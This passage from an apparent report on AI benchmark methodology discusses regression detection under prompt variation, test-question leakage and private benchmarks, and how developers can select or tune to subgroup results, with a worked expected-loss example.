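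A spread of averages still doesn't show which items fail. The two conditions in the trap example would appear as two templates that both score 90.0%, with no spread. The statistical model also assumes that a stronger template raises the pass probability of every item. If two templates have the same $\theta_c$, it predicts the same pass probability for both on every item, so it can't represent a prompt that fixes traps and breaks other questions. Its estimate of the average may still be good, because the errors in its predictions can cancel. But a tester who wants to find regressions should count only observed answers, not the ones PromptEval filled in.

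### Leaked test questions

New models may score well on a benchmark because their training data included its questions and answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, publishes its results but none of its scored items. The researchers plan to release only examples that were never part of the live test, including 10 to 20 grammar items per language. Some risk remains because they have to send the live items to some providers under standard terms of service.

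A trusted body could also run the tests. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST's new AITE platform evaluates models on blind data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between the owners of a benchmark and everyone else, and that open data help more researchers detect leaks. This only partly answers the objection, because detecting a leak doesn't make the benchmark usable again. But much of the benefit of open data doesn't require publishing the questions. A file listing each item's number, subgroup label and marks under each prompt is enough to calculate every line of the short report and to reweight the score. Researchers would need the questions themselves to check the answer key or discover a new subgroup, so the benchmark's owner could give selected researchers access to them or publish them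 when the benchmark is retired.

### Choosing subgroups and tuning to them

Subgroup results give developers more ways to mislead. In the example, "accuracy on trap questions rose by 80 points" is true but leaves out the 16 regressions. A developer can guard against this by listing the subgroups before the test and reporting results for all of them, as well as for the items that belong to none. Item-level data also let outsiders try other groupings. Critics can then search for an embarrassing subgroup as easily as developers can search for a flattering one, so whatever either side finds needs to be confirmed on new items.

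Publishing the worst subgroup's score also gives developers a reason to tune their prompts to raise it. Suppose a new prompt gets 19 of the 20 trap items right instead of 17, but only 853 of the other 980 instead of 883. The worst subgroup's score rises from 85%, on the trap items, to 87%, on the other items, while the total falls from 900 right answers to 872. If real use has the same mix of items as the benchmark, the new prompt is clearly worse when all errors are equally serious. It is better when an error on a trap item is fifty times as serious as any other, because the expected loss falls from 247 to 177. The new prompt has the higher worst-subgroup score in both cases, so a developer should choose between prompts by their expected loss and use the worst subgroup only as a check, which here depends on two of the twenty trap items.
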